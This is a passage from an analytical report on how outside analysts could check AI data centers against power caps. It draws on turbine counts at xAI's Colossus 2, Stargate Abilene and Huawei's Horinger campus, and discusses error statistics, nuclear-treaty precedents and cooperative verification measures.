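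The figure of 27 turbines stayed in use after it was out of date. The NAACP alleges that xAI installed turbines between August 1 and December 18, 2025. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted* that the company acknowledged 27 in January, so the number was probably about a month old when it became public. Mississippi Free Press' *Mississippi Permit Board Grants xAI's Request for 41 Southaven Gas Turbines* still put the number at 27 in March, and the NAACP's complaint alleged "at least 27" as of April 7. But according to Cleanview, another 19 turbines, totaling about 500 MW, arrived between March and May.

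In May the public counts differed by almost a factor of two. Earthjustice's *NAACP Asks Court for Emergency Action to Stop Illegal Air Pollution* gives the plaintiffs' count as 33, including six large new turbines. Cleanview reports that state regulators later confirmed 46, and Cleanview itself counted 59 in the May 13 image. Newly arrived turbines may explain part of the difference, but the plaintiffs probably missed some, even though they had a strong incentive to find as many as possible.

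Stanciuc reports that emails between regulators and xAI's representatives, which Reuters described on July 14, gave the same number as the satellite count, 59. An analyst with the May image could have known the number two months earlier. Stanciuc's headline has xAI "running" all 59, but the operating records for June show that an average of only about 30 ran at once.

Outsiders could count the turbines more easily than they could estimate their capacity. Cleanview estimated that the 59 turbines had a capacity of about 1.3 GW, but the plant reached about 1.5 GW that month. If no turbines arrived after the image was taken, the estimate was about 13 percent too low.

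The most complete record came from a July order agreed between Mississippi's environmental commission and an xAI subsidiary. Gauld and colleagues report that its appendix lists each turbine's type, emission controls, nameplate capacity, expected output, arrival date and retirement date. The 69 turbines have a total nameplate capacity of 1,770.72 MW. Gaffney, in *SpaceXAI's Colossus data center is fueling a massive backlash*, puts the total at about 1,775 MW.

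An analyst can use the arrival dates to reconstruct the plant's capacity on any earlier day, but only in hindsight. Under the order, xAI is to remove the temporary turbines between August 2026 and July 2027 (Campbell, 2026, *SpaceXAI says it will take a year to fully remove unpermitted gas*). Anyone with new images can check the number of turbines left against that schedule.

### The dispute over a gigawatt

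On January 17, 2026, Musk announced that Colossus 2 was operating as the "First Gigawatt training cluster in the world" and would reach 1.5 GW in April. Two days later, Epoch AI posted a satellite image and replied that the site lacked the cooling to run 550,000 Blackwell GPUs at full power, even in winter. According to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*, Epoch AI estimated the site's cooling capacity at about 350 MW and expected the site to reach 1 GW in May.

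The power supply also contradicts Musk's claim. The site had no utility power, and the 27 turbines that xAI acknowledged that month had a combined nameplate capacity of about 495 MW. Batteries could have added to that for a few hours at most.

Musk may have meant the power of all the servers xAI planned to install, not just those running in January. A stock-market filing by SpaceX, xAI's parent company, describes the first cluster as about 110,000 GPUs with 210 MW of "compute power", which Epoch AI takes to mean the power of the GPU servers. That is 1.9 kW per GPU, so 550,000 GPUs would need about 1,050 MW.

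Epoch AI's record shows how its estimates of IT power developed afterward. The last column assumes a peak PUE of 1.4.

| Date of estimate | IT power | Facility power |
|---|---|---|
| January 13, 2026 | 239 MW | 335 MW |
| April 6, 2026 | 490 MW | 686 MW |
| June 15, 2026 | 946 MW | 1,324 MW |

If 1 GW means facility power, Epoch AI's forecast was about right, because a straight line between the April and June estimates crosses 1 GW around May 10. If it means IT power, the site was still slightly short in mid-June. Musk's date for 1.5 GW was much too early by either measure, and Epoch AI now expects 1.5 GW of IT power in early 2027.

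These later figures are less independent than Epoch AI's January estimate from the cooling. Each of the three IT estimates equals the server power in the SpaceX filing multiplied by 1.14, Epoch AI's usual factor for other equipment. For June, the filing's total is at least 830 MW, and 830 × 1.14 is 946. The filing described the last 400 MW or more as the next phase of expansion, so Epoch AI used images to judge whether xAI had completed that phase. Epoch AI calculated that the cooling could support about 850 MW of IT power and the turbines about 900 MW.

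The two results are 10 and 5 percent below 946 MW, well within the methods' errors, so they support the conclusion that xAI had finished most of the expansion but can't confirm that it had finished all of it.

### Colossus 2 on two dates

In late January 2026, Floodlight found from drone footage that 15 of the 27 turbines were running. Public records it obtained showed that 18 had run at some point since November.

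The output of the fifteen running turbines depended on their size and load. Cleanview's timeline lists seven 35 MW turbines operating by September 2025, which leaves about 250 MW for the other twenty, or 12.5 MW each. The fifteen would have produced 345 MW if they included all seven large turbines and ran at full power, but only about 113 MW if they included none of the large ones and ran at 60 percent load.

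The table compares the evidence for January with that for June, assuming a peak PUE of 1.4 and no grid supply on either date.

| Evidence | Late January 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Grid supply | 0 MW | 0 MW |
| Turbines, nameplate capacity | 495 MW | 1,300 to 1,500 MW |
| Cooling, converted to facility power | 350 to 490 MW | About 1,190 MW |
| Epoch AI's IT estimate, converted to facility power | 335 MW | 1,324 MW |
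| Turbines running | 15 of 27 | About 30 of 59 on average |
| Draw implied by the running turbines | 113 to 345 MW | 463 to 772 MW |

In January, the turbines and cooling each limited the site to just under 500 MW, but neither gave a lower limit. The thermal footage showed that the site was running and lowered the upper limit from about 490 to 345 MW. The 345 MW limit applied only at the moment of filming, and the site could have drawn more an hour later.

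The June range for draw comes from the operating records that Qiang and colleagues used. Their central estimate of 617 MW is less than half the facility power implied by Epoch AI's IT estimate. Without those records, an analyst could only have put the draw between zero and an upper limit of roughly 1.2 to 1.5 GW.

The site may not have been able to use all of its estimated capacity that month. At 35 °C, the turbines' maximum output would fall to between 1,120 and 1,290 MW. That is less than 1,324 MW, so xAI could not have run every server at full power at that temperature unless the real peak PUE was below 1.4 or batteries covered the difference.

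### What regulators and courts have decided

In March 2026 Mississippi's permit board approved 41 permanent turbines with about 1.2 GW of capacity. The NAACP appealed, arguing that the state should have required pollution cuts elsewhere in the area to offset the plant's emissions. The board upheld the permit after a hearing on November 9 and 10 (Ireland, 2026, *Mississippi Regulators Uphold Permit Authorizing Permanent Turbines at SpaceX Southaven Plant*). The permit does not cover the temporary turbines.

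The NAACP sued over those turbines on April 14. Earthjustice's *NAACP Sues xAI for Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plant* summarizes the claim that xAI built and ran a power plant without the required air permits. The NAACP wants the court to stop the turbines, require better emission controls and impose penalties. In May it also asked for a preliminary injunction, which would stop the turbines while the case continues.

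In October, Judge Debra Brown rejected two attempts to end the case. Truthout's *Federal Judge Denies Motion by xAI to Dismiss NAACP Lawsuit* dates the ruling against the Justice Department to October 19 and the ruling against xAI to October 30. The Justice Department may still take part in the case, according to Mississippi Today's *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (2026).

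In the second ruling, the court found that the turbines are not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's air rules, rejecting xAI's main reason for not seeking permits. The court has not decided whether xAI broke the law, and the complaint's figures for turbines and pollution remain allegations. The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive* (2026) reports that the injunction request was still undecided after that ruling.

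The state regulator says the ruling does not bind it, because it is not a party to the case. Its policy allowed temporary turbines to run for up to 12 months without a permit, and it has since given some of them another five months because the permanent turbines are late, Mississippi Today reports.

### What the evidence depended on

Much of what outsiders learned about private generation at Colossus depended on open airspace, public records and litigation. Black fabric covers the fence around the Southaven plant, and Gaffney describes the site as mostly hidden from the road. But photographers could fly over Colossus 1, and Floodlight could fly a thermal drone over both sites. A foreign government could forbid such flights.

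Public records supplied most of the details that images lacked, including turbine models, arrival dates and running hours. The SpaceX filing gave the number and power of the chips. In the lawsuit, xAI responded to the injunction request by saying that its data centers "cannot currently function" without the turbines, according to Cleanview. That statement is better evidence than the lack of a visible substation that the site had no adequate alternative supply.

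Even regulators with legal authority over a site can be slow to notice construction. Mississippi Today's *SpaceXAI Started Southaven Data Center Construction Without Water Permits, Mississippi Alleges* reports that state officials learned in a July 2026 meeting that xAI had begun work affecting about 30 acres in Southaven. Inspectors visited the next day and found that work at one property seemed to have started around the beginning of the year. Regular satellite images could have shown the work months earlier.

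An analyst with only satellite data could still have counted the chillers in August 2025, noticed the lack of cooling in January 2026, counted the 59 turbines in May, and used TEMPO to detect the exhaust. Commercial thermal satellites may now be able to replace some of the drone flights. The turbines' operating records would be the hardest evidence to replace.

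## Combining the evidence and testing it against a cap

No outside method measures both a data center's capacity and its draw, and some miss private generation entirely, so an analyst checking a site against a power cap has to combine several. It helps to look first for a firm upper limit on the site's draw, because if that limit is below the cap, the site complies and no estimate is needed.

1. Choose a date, and use only evidence that describes the site on that date.
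2. Add up the most power the site could get from the grid and from private generators.
3. Work out how much heat the cooling equipment can remove, and from that the capacity of the servers.
4. Estimate how much of that capacity the site uses.
5. Compare the results and look for contradictions.

If the total from the second step is below the cap and the analyst has found every source of power, the site complies and the work can stop there. Otherwise the analyst needs the other methods.

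| Method | What it measures | Limit or estimate | Typical error | Sees private generation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines and transformers | Most the site can import | Upper limit | Not measured | No |
| Counting generators | Most a private plant can produce | Upper limit | 13 percent too low in one check | Yes, if the analyst finds the plant |
| Cooling equipment | IT capacity | Estimate | Often within a factor of 1.4, sometimes 2 | Yes |
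| Number of chips | IT capacity | Estimate | Smaller than for cooling | Yes |
| Thermal images | Which equipment is warm | Sign of operation | No tested conversion to MW | Yes |
| Regional load | Grid import | Estimate | About 90 to 140 MW after a month, in a 20 GW region | No |
| Nitrogen oxides | Output of a private plant | Estimate | A factor of 2 or more | Yes, unless the exhaust is clean |
| Gas deliveries | Output of a private plant | Estimate | About 20 percent | Yes, if it burns pipeline gas |

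### Stargate Abilene

Stargate Abilene shows that compliance with a cap can depend on an estimated opening date. Epoch AI's directory entry, *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, lists 103 MW of IT power for each of the site's eight buildings. On September 10, 2026, an executive at Oracle, which owns the chips, said that six buildings with 618 MW had been delivered. The entry raises the total to 824 MW on November 1, although Oracle had given no date for the last two buildings. Epoch AI assumed that Building 8 would open seven months after an image from March, because Building 3 had opened about seven months after reaching a similar stage. Under a 700 MW cap on IT power, the site would have complied in September, but whether it still complied in November would depend on that assumption.

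Images alone were not enough to determine when Buildings 3 and 4 started operating. Both buildings looked complete from above on March 24, but Oracle posted on April 22 that 200 MW was operating, about the capacity of the first two buildings. Epoch AI therefore estimated that Buildings 3 and 4 started in late May.

The site has an older substation of 200 MW and a newer one of 1 GW. Cleanview counts another 360 MW of gas turbines from permit documents, so the site could get at most about 1,560 MW from this equipment.

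Epoch AI compared six estimates of the site's power capacity, some from direct reports and others from its cooling and chip models. They ranged from 139 to 190 MW of facility power per building, and Epoch AI judged 147 MW the most trustworthy and consistent value. The total for eight buildings is 1,176 MW, with a range of 1,112 to 1,520 MW. Even the top of the range is below the supply limit, so the supply evidence can't rule it out. If a cap allowed 1,200 MW of facility power, whether the site appeared to comply would depend on which of the six estimates the analyst trusted. At the typical 60 to 80 percent of capacity, the site's average draw would be roughly 710 to 940 MW.

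The fifth step reveals a contradiction at an earlier date. According to the directory entry, the 200 MW substation could power the first two buildings, and the second opened in December 2025. But at 147 MW each, the buildings would need 294 MW at full load, and their servers alone would need 206 MW. The substation may be able to carry more than 200 MW, or the servers may not have been running at full power. The gas turbines could also have supplied the difference, since five were in place by late September. In that case, an analyst who took the substation's capacity as the limit would have missed up to 94 MW.

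### Sources that share an origin

The six estimates for Abilene are surprisingly close, with the highest only 1.37 times the lowest. If they were independent and each had the error Epoch AI expects of its IT power estimates, the highest would typically be nearly twice the lowest, and they would come this close only about 4 percent of the time. Some of the sources may be more accurate than usual, because a developer should know its own buildings, and others may be repeating the same figure.

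Oracle's figure of 618 MW is probably not independent of the 103 MW per building that the developer, Crusoe, had reported earlier, because it is exactly six times as large. Two separate measurements would rarely match to the megawatt, so Oracle may have taken the number from Crusoe, or both may have taken it from the same design. Oracle's statement is good evidence that six buildings were ready but little evidence that 103 MW is right, so an analyst who counted it as a second measurement would be too confident in that figure.

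Estimates drawn from different documents can also share an error. If an analyst converts both a substation's rating and a gas plant's capacity to IT power with a peak PUE of 1.4, and the true value is 1.2, both results will be 14 percent too low even though they agree with each other.

Chip data can lead to circular reasoning. Epoch AI sometimes infers the type of chip in a data center from estimates of which companies own which chips, but its estimate of xAI's chips came from its analysis of xAI's data centers. Using that estimate to confirm the data centers' power would only repeat the original analysis. Epoch AI says it avoids this by relying only on the independent parts of its ownership data.

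Repeating one method reduces only some of its errors. Gauld and colleagues multiplied all their two-week estimates of the Southaven plant's emissions by the same correction factor, which is uncertain by about 8 percent. More weeks of data would reduce the effect of wind errors but not that 8 percent uncertainty.

### A 500 MW cap on IT capacity

Take a cap of 500 MW on IT capacity and a site that an analyst estimates at 600 MW. The chance that the site is really above the cap depends on the error in the estimate, here Epoch AI's expected factor of 1.4 for 80 percent of estimates. If the errors are lognormal, meaning that their logarithms follow the usual bell curve, an estimate is as likely to be 1.4 times too high as 1.4 times too low. The middle 80 percent of a bell curve lies within 1.28 standard deviations of its center, so:

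**Standard deviation = ln 1.4 ÷ 1.28 ≈ 0.263**

**Distance from the cap = ln (600 ÷ 500) ÷ 0.263 ≈ 0.69 standard deviations**

About 76 percent of a bell curve lies below that point, so there is a 76 percent chance that the site breaches the cap. To be 95 percent confident of a breach, the analyst needs an estimate at least 1.64 standard deviations above the cap, or about 770 MW. The estimate must be no higher than about 325 MW for the analyst to be 95 percent confident that the site complies. Estimates between those two figures are inconclusive by that standard.

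A second estimate of equal quality narrows the gap if it is independent. Because the errors are ratios, the analyst combines the two estimates by multiplying them and taking the square root, so 550 and 840 MW combine to 680 MW. The standard deviation falls by a factor of √2, to about 0.186, and a combined estimate of about 680 MW is enough for 95 percent confidence. That threshold rises to about 730 MW if the two errors have a correlation of 0.5, and returns to 770 MW if both estimates come from the same source.

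The 76 percent figure also depends on the analyst having no evidence either way before making the estimate. If the analyst already had good reason to think that capacities above the cap were only a ninth as likely as those below it, the same 600 MW estimate would leave a 26 percent chance of breach. Prior evidence is awkward to use in a treaty because the parties would probably disagree about it.

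The lognormal curve may also understate the chance of a very large error. Under it, an estimate would be wrong by a factor of three or more only about once in 35,000 tries. Yet Epoch AI misread the cooling equipment at Fairwater and, if Lockwood is right about the site, made an error of about that size. A smaller error could pass unnoticed. The factor of 1.4 also applies to all of Epoch AI's IT power estimates, including some based on chips. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* describes the chip method as more reliable than the cooling method, so an estimate from cooling alone probably has a larger error.

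### False accusations and missed breaches

A high standard of proof protects owners who comply, but also many who exceed the cap. The table shows how often an analyst would accuse a site under three rules. A site at exactly 500 MW complies.

| True IT capacity | One estimate above 500 MW | One estimate above 770 MW | Two independent estimates, combined value above 680 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 MW | 20% | Under 1% | Under 1% |
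| 500 MW | 50% | 5% | 5% |
| 600 MW | 76% | 17% | 25% |
| 800 MW | 96% | 56% | 81% |
| 1,000 MW | Over 99% | 84% | 98% |

Under the 770 MW rule, an owner who built 600 MW would have an 83 percent chance of avoiding an accusation. The chance of catching a violator would reach 95 percent only at a true capacity of nearly 1,190 MW, more than twice the cap. Lowering the threshold to 500 MW would catch many more violators, but it would wrongly accuse half of the owners who built exactly to the limit, as a cap would encourage them to do.

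The right threshold depends on how harmful each mistake is. If a false accusation does as much harm as a missed breach, the analyst should accuse whenever a breach is more likely than not, which here means any estimate above 500 MW. If it does nine times as much harm, the analyst should wait for 90 percent confidence, which corresponds to an estimate of 700 MW. The 95 percent standard makes sense if a false accusation is 19 times as harmful. A government could reasonably ask the owner for an explanation at much lower confidence.

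Checking many sites raises the chance of at least one false accusation. If twenty sites were all built to exactly 500 MW and the errors were independent, there would be a 64 percent chance that at least one estimate exceeded 770 MW.

The United States and the Soviet Union had a similar problem with nuclear tests. Their Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground explosions to 150 kilotons, and each side estimated the other's tests from seismic waves. According to the conference paper *Seismic methods for verifying test ban treaties*, detecting an explosion of that size and identifying it as nuclear were easy, but estimating its yield was "remarkably contentious". With a known AI campus, the difficulty likewise lies in estimating how much power it draws.

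*Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests* (Evernden and Marsh, 1987) argues that some American analysts had not properly allowed for geological differences between the two countries' test sites, so they overestimated Soviet yields and wrongly claimed that the Soviet Union had broken the limit on yields. Data from more Soviet tests would not have corrected the error, because it affected every estimate.

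The cooling method could go wrong in the same way. Most of the data centers in Epoch AI's database are American. If Chinese manufacturers typically got less cooling from the same number and size of fans, an analyst who relied on data from American equipment would overestimate the power draw of every Chinese site. Several sites might then seem to exceed a cap, and together they could look like stronger evidence than any one estimate, even though the same error affected them all.

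Even with better measurements, the parties would still have to choose a threshold. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for the US Congress, argues that whether a treaty is verifiable depends on a judgment about how much risk is acceptable and which violations are significant. For a 500 MW cap, the parties would have to decide whether an extra 100 MW matters enough to justify the false accusations that come with trying to detect it.

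### If the cap is on draw

Satellite images give much weaker evidence about a cap on draw. If the 500 MW limit applied to average IT draw, the site with an estimated capacity of 600 MW would probably comply, since it would draw 420 MW at 70 percent of capacity. The chance of a breach is about 27 percent, assuming an 80 percent probability that a site uses between 60 and 80 percent of its capacity. The estimated capacity would have to reach about 1,140 MW to give 95 percent confidence of a breach.

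Even that would prove little, because an owner who had agreed to a cap on power draw might deliberately run a large site below the usual level. A 1,140 MW site could comply by using less than 44 percent of its capacity.

To find a breach, the analyst has to measure all the power going in. Imagine that a month of regional load data puts a site's average import at 300 MW, with a standard error of 90 MW, and gas deliveries put its turbines' average output at 250 MW, with a standard error of 40 MW. If the errors are independent, the total and its error are:

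**300 + 250 = 550 MW**

**√(90² + 40²) ≈ 98 MW**

This gives about a 69 percent chance that the facility's average power exceeds a 500 MW cap. The estimated total would need to reach roughly 660 MW for 95 percent confidence in a breach. Better gas data would barely help, because most of the error comes from the load data.

An hourly limit is even harder to check. Epoch AI lists five high-resolution images of Abilene and seven of Huawei's Horinger campus, so its record of each site covers only a few moments over a year or more. If a site exceeded an hourly limit 5 percent of the time, or 438 hours a year, twelve images taken at random moments would have only a 46 percent chance of capturing any of those hours. An owner who knew when satellites passed overhead could also schedule the heaviest work for other hours.

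Grid import can change within seconds without a similar change in draw. DCD Magazine's *A French revolution* describes an equipment fault in Northern Virginia that made 60 data centers, using 1,500 MW in total, switch to their backup generators at once.

### Huawei's Horinger data center

The data center campus in Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, China, is a test of the procedure in a place where few local records are public. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page lists a November 2026 report by Ben Cottier that estimates the campus's computing capacity at 7 percent of Colossus 2's. As Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* explains, Epoch AI estimated the power from the cooling equipment and used Huawei's sales to estimate the chips, allowing for a delay between sale and installation. It put the capacity at 286 MW in four buildings, three of which were operating, and compared this with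 a 304 MW substation and 230 MW of backup generators.

Epoch AI's directory lists 170 MW of IT power for the three operating buildings and a projected 216 MW once the fourth opens. The expected error of a factor of 1.4 gives a range of about 120 to 240 MW for the current figure. Epoch AI lowered that figure from 184 MW to 170 MW on November 6, 2026 (*AI data centers updates*), a small change compared with the range.

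The difference between 286 and 216 MW probably comes from empty racks. Epoch AI multiplies each building's capacity by 76 percent, the reported share of occupied racks in the surrounding Horinger New Area, and 76 percent of 286 MW is 217 MW. If so, the three operating buildings could support about 224 MW, rather than the estimated 170 MW, if Huawei filled every rack. Under a 200 MW cap, the chance of a breach would be about 27 percent with the 170 MW estimate and 67 percent with the 224 MW estimate. The agreement would have to specify whether space for more servers counts as capacity, since Huawei could fill the racks without changing anything visible from above.

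The occupancy rate is also an average for a much larger area. ABC Color's *Mongolia Interior, la región china que pasa de la ganadería* (2026) reports that the Horinger New Area has 62 data center projects at various stages. Huawei's racks could be much fuller or emptier than those of its neighbors.

Four full buildings with 286 MW of IT power would need about 400 MW at a peak PUE of 1.4, far more than the 304 MW the substation can supply. With 216 MW of IT power, they would need 302 MW, which just fits. If the IT power is 286 MW, either the buildings can't all run full at maximum power, the site is more efficient than assumed, or it has another source of electricity. But Xataka doesn't specify whether the 286 MW is IT or facility power. If it is facility power, the substation could supply all of it.

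Nearby wind or solar farms may also supply the campus directly. A local official told the news agency EFE that over 85 percent of the electricity for the area's data centers comes from green sources such as these, but an analyst would need to trace the lines from the farms to find out whether any run to the campus. The area also has several large data centers close together, and ABC Color describes workers building a 220 kV substation for one owned by China Mobile, so an analyst could easily assign a substation to the wrong customer.

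Horinger's draw is even less certain than its capacity. ABC Color cites an estimate by the Chinese technology company Tencent that computing centers in China use their GPUs less than 30 percent of the time on average. Idle servers still draw some power. If they drew a third as much as busy ones, a site with 30 percent use would draw about 53 percent of its capacity. At Horinger that would be 91 MW, less than the 100 to 135 MW that typical use would imply. Tencent's estimate suggests that a range based on other data centers may be too high for Horinger, though the estimate is not specific to Huawei.

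## Writing a power cap that private generation does not defeat

A 300 MW cap could limit the power a site imports from the grid, the power it uses, the power its grid connection and generators could supply, or the heat its cooling equipment can remove. Whether a site with its own turbines complies depends on which of these the cap limits. Suppose an analyst estimates that the earlier site, which has a 150 MW grid connection and 400 MW of gas turbines, has a cooling capacity of 280 MW.

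The site complies with a cap on grid import, however much power its turbines generate. It breaches a cap on supply capacity, because its capacity is 550 MW even if the turbines never start. Whether it complies with a cap on facility draw is uncertain, because its draw could be above 300 MW one day and below it the next. Compliance with a cap on cooling capacity is also uncertain, because the estimate could be off by a factor of 1.4 either way, which puts the true figure between 200 and 390 MW.

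| What the cap limits | What outsiders can check | Effect of private generation | Lawful activity it would wrongly catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid import | Upper limit from lines and transformers, rough draw from regional load | Defeats the cap, because turbine power doesn't count | Buying all of a site's power from the utility |
| Facility draw | Very little from images, a rough total from load and gas data | Removes evidence, but the power still counts | Brief peaks in a heat wave |
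| Supply capacity | A count of equipment, if analysts find every source | Counts toward the limit | Keeping spare lines, backup generators or solar panels |
| Cooling capacity | Often within a factor of 1.4 | None | Keeping spare chillers, or building in a hot climate |

A cap on grid import would also encourage private generation. A 320 MW data center that bought all its power from the utility would exceed the cap, while a 700 MW one that got 400 MW from its own turbines would comply. Owners who reached the limit could keep growing by adding private generation, which is the supply outsiders find hardest to measure.

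A cap on supply capacity avoids this, but it penalizes owners for installing backup equipment. Suppose a 200 MW data center has two 200 MW grid circuits, in case one fails, and 200 MW of diesel generators. Its supply capacity is 600 MW, three times what it can use. The agreement could exempt backup equipment, but images can't show whether a turbine is only a backup, so each exempt machine would need a seal or a meter.

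A limit on cooling capacity would apply regardless of the source of the power. But the same servers need more cooling equipment in Arizona than in Finland, so a single limit would be stricter in hot climates. It would also miss buildings with no visible cooling equipment.

Of the four, facility draw most closely tracks the site's activity, and private generation can't change whether a site complies with a cap on it. The agreement would have to specify an averaging period, because a site can average 280 MW over a month and still reach 330 MW on a hot afternoon. The main drawback is that outsiders can barely check compliance without the host's help.

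None of these limits distinguishes AI from other computing, so each would also apply to a large site that runs ordinary cloud services. Meters wouldn't solve this, because even detailed power readings from inside a data center don't yet reliably show what kind of work it is doing, as Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) note in *Verification for International AI Governance*.

### A high cap checked by imagery alone

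States could avoid asking for the host's help by setting the cap so high that only enormous sites could break it, and by accusing an owner only when the estimate is far above the limit. They could start checking such a cap with satellites they already have. Wasil and colleagues suggest that a ban on interfering with satellites could help, like the one in the START treaties, which cut American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons.

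Private generation is also easier to detect at this scale. Supplying 1 GW takes at least 29 trailer-mounted turbines of 35 MW each, not counting spares, and usually a large gas pipeline. Few sites are big enough to need monitoring, so analysts could photograph each one often.

The objection is that the margin would make the cap very loose. Under the standard used earlier for a 500 MW cap, an analyst wrongly accuses 5 percent of owners who build exactly to the limit. With one estimate, the analyst has a 95 percent chance of catching a site only if it is at least about 2.4 times the cap. For a 1 GW cap on IT capacity, the site would have to reach about 2.4 GW, more than twice the size of any site in Epoch AI's directory. A second, independent estimate would lower that figure to about 1.8 GW.

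The parties could instead lower the cap to allow for the error. To be 95 percent sure of catching a 1 GW site from one estimate, they would need a cap of about 420 MW. That would put New Carlisle, Colossus 2 and Stargate Abilene in breach from the start, so their owners would probably resist it.

The amount of computing possible under the cap would also keep growing as chips improved. A cap verified only by imagery could therefore stop a country from building a campus of several gigawatts, but it would do little to slow AI development at existing sites.

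*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organization RAND, treats satellite images as only a supplement to other methods, because it considers them too limited or too easy to evade to verify compliance alone. But the paper mainly covers rules about AI models, data and code, which no photograph can show. Images are more useful for verifying a limit on equipment that stands outdoors.

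### What a host could share

With the host's cooperation, the margin could be much smaller. A precedent is the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which was signed in 1974 but took effect only in 1990, after the two sides agreed on a protocol that let each measure the other's larger explosions at the test site. A power cap could use similar arrangements, though each would reveal something about the host.

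**Declarations** are the simplest. The host would list every grid circuit, generator, battery, private line and gas connection that could supply the site, with its capacity and location. An analyst who counts 33 turbines where the host declared 27 has found a violation without estimating the site's power. According to Wasil and colleagues, the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, already checks states' reports against satellite images.

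US permits and surveys already contain some of this information, but an islanded plant can be missing from most of them. A declaration would also cover what images can't show, such as whether the wiring lets a site use both its power sources at once.

In return, the host would reveal its expansion plans and part of the layout of its power system, which an enemy could use to choose targets. Harack and colleagues suggest that secure software could compare the host's declaration with the inspecting state's intelligence without showing either state the other's data. They warn that this could still leak information. The inspecting state could design its questions to map the host's grid, and the host could learn how much the inspecting state's satellites can detect.

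Sealed meters on every feed, including those for exports and batteries, would give the site's total draw. Meters on the cables that enter the server buildings and cooling plant would give a second total that includes power from any source. Billing meters are usually accurate to within about 1 percent, so almost all the remaining doubt would be about whether every feed has a meter.

Baker and colleagues propose using power meters to estimate how much computing a data center has done, then checking whether the owner's declared work accounts for it. This is harder than checking a cap in megawatts, because converting power into computing adds error. Keeping that error small might take a sensor for every AI chip, which would mean millions of devices. A megawatt cap needs no conversion, so a site might need only a few dozen meters.

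The host would worry about spying, and Baker and colleagues warn that a measuring device could hide functions for espionage or sabotage. They suggest using simple designs that both sides have examined, taking apart a random sample of the devices, and physically limiting what each one can transmit.

The readings can also be sensitive. Harack and colleagues cite research in which measuring one GPU's power 1,000 times a second exposed data it was processing, despite security features meant to protect that data. Totals for a whole site don't carry this risk, but an outsider could still use them to estimate how much computing the site does, and hourly totals might show when a large training run starts and ends.

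The host can limit even that exposure with a cryptographic commitment, a technique that Harack and colleagues describe for digital data in general. For each hourly reading, the host would give inspectors a short code calculated from the reading, which doesn't reveal the reading itself. Inspectors would later choose some hours at random and ask for those readings, and the codes would show whether the host had changed any of them. If a site exceeded its limit in 5 percent of hours, checking 60 random hours would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one:

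**1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95**

The host would reveal less than 1 percent of the year's readings. The codes can't show that a meter was accurate in the first place, so inspectors would still need to check the seals.

**Gas-meter and stack data** would provide a separate check on the turbines. Suppose a plant burns 72,000 million Btu of gas a day. An analyst who knows only that its heat rate is between 9 and 13 million Btu per megawatt-hour could estimate its average output as anywhere from 231 to 333 MW. If the host shared a test showing a heat rate of 10, give or take 3 percent, the range would narrow to about 291 to 309 MW.

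Stack monitors would show which turbines ran and how much each emitted, even where exhaust treatment hides the plume from satellites. The data would also reveal the plant's efficiency, its maintenance schedule and how much fuel it depends on. If the plant also supplied a factory or a military base, the data could reveal something about that customer's demand.

**Agreed overflights** would help analysts find undeclared generators and see which machines are hot, even in countries that would otherwise close their airspace. The Treaty on Open Skies, in force since 2002, lets members fly unarmed aircraft with agreed sensors over one another's territory. The United States left in 2020 and Russia in 2021. The treaty limits infrared images to a resolution of 50 cm, which is sharp enough to distinguish individual turbines.

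Flights would need to cover several kilometers around each campus, because a power plant can be well outside the fence. They would also photograph whatever else is nearby, which could rule them out near military bases. The host would know about each flight in advance and could choose what to run that day, so overflights are better for counting machines than for measuring typical output.

**Short visits** would let inspectors read the ratings on transformers, check the seals and look inside the buildings that house the switching equipment. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* (2026) of Scher and Thiergart's report describes more demanding inspections, in which visitors count chips, check them for tampering and set up cameras. To check a power cap, inspectors could mostly stay in the electrical rooms and equipment yards and wouldn't need access to the servers, though they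 would still learn about the site's layout and suppliers.

Harack and colleagues expect inspectors to be busiest at the start of an agreement. Afterward, inspectors would return at random times, when the host changes equipment, or when the other side demands a visit. Baker and colleagues point to the nuclear practice of comparing a building with its plans during construction, which would help with buried cables and pipes. In nuclear arms control, the host's staff accompany inspectors throughout, which limits what the inspectors can learn beyond the purpose of the visit.

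Not every site would need all these measures. The agreement could limit facility draw to 300 MW and require only a declaration and satellite images if all of a site's power sources together could supply less than that. An owner who wanted more supply, for backup or growth, would have to accept meters and visits.

Under this rule, the 200 MW data center with 600 MW of supply could keep its spare circuit and diesel generators. The site with 400 MW of turbines could keep those, but meters would record their output. Private generation would no longer defeat the cap, because every declared turbine would either count toward the supply limit or have a meter. The remaining weakness is undeclared equipment.

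Baker and colleagues suggest treating a refusal to cooperate with checks as a violation in itself. Without such a rule, a host could block a visit whenever the meters or images raised suspicion.

### Divided and undeclared sites

A cap on each site does not limit the total. Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 would each comply with a 1 GW cap on IT capacity, although together they have about 1.29 GW. If sites can train a model together, an owner can stay within the cap by building several sites instead of one. Harack and colleagues start from the deliberately pessimistic assumption that such training will lose little efficiency, so agreements will have to cover small data centers too.

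The agreement could treat sites as one if they share an owner or a power plant, but owners could reorganize to avoid this. Scher and Thiergart describe a more direct remedy, limiting how much data can move between groups of chips. The limit would leave enough capacity to answer users' questions but not enough to train a model across groups efficiently. Checking it would require physical access to the data centers.

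A cap on the total power draw of a country's data centers would remove the reason to split up sites, but the analyst would have to find all of them. Harack and colleagues think that even coarse power data could expose data centers missing from a state's declaration. Private generation weakens this check. Koopmanschap and Barten add that policies encouraging data centers to supply their own power could make off-grid sites seem normal.

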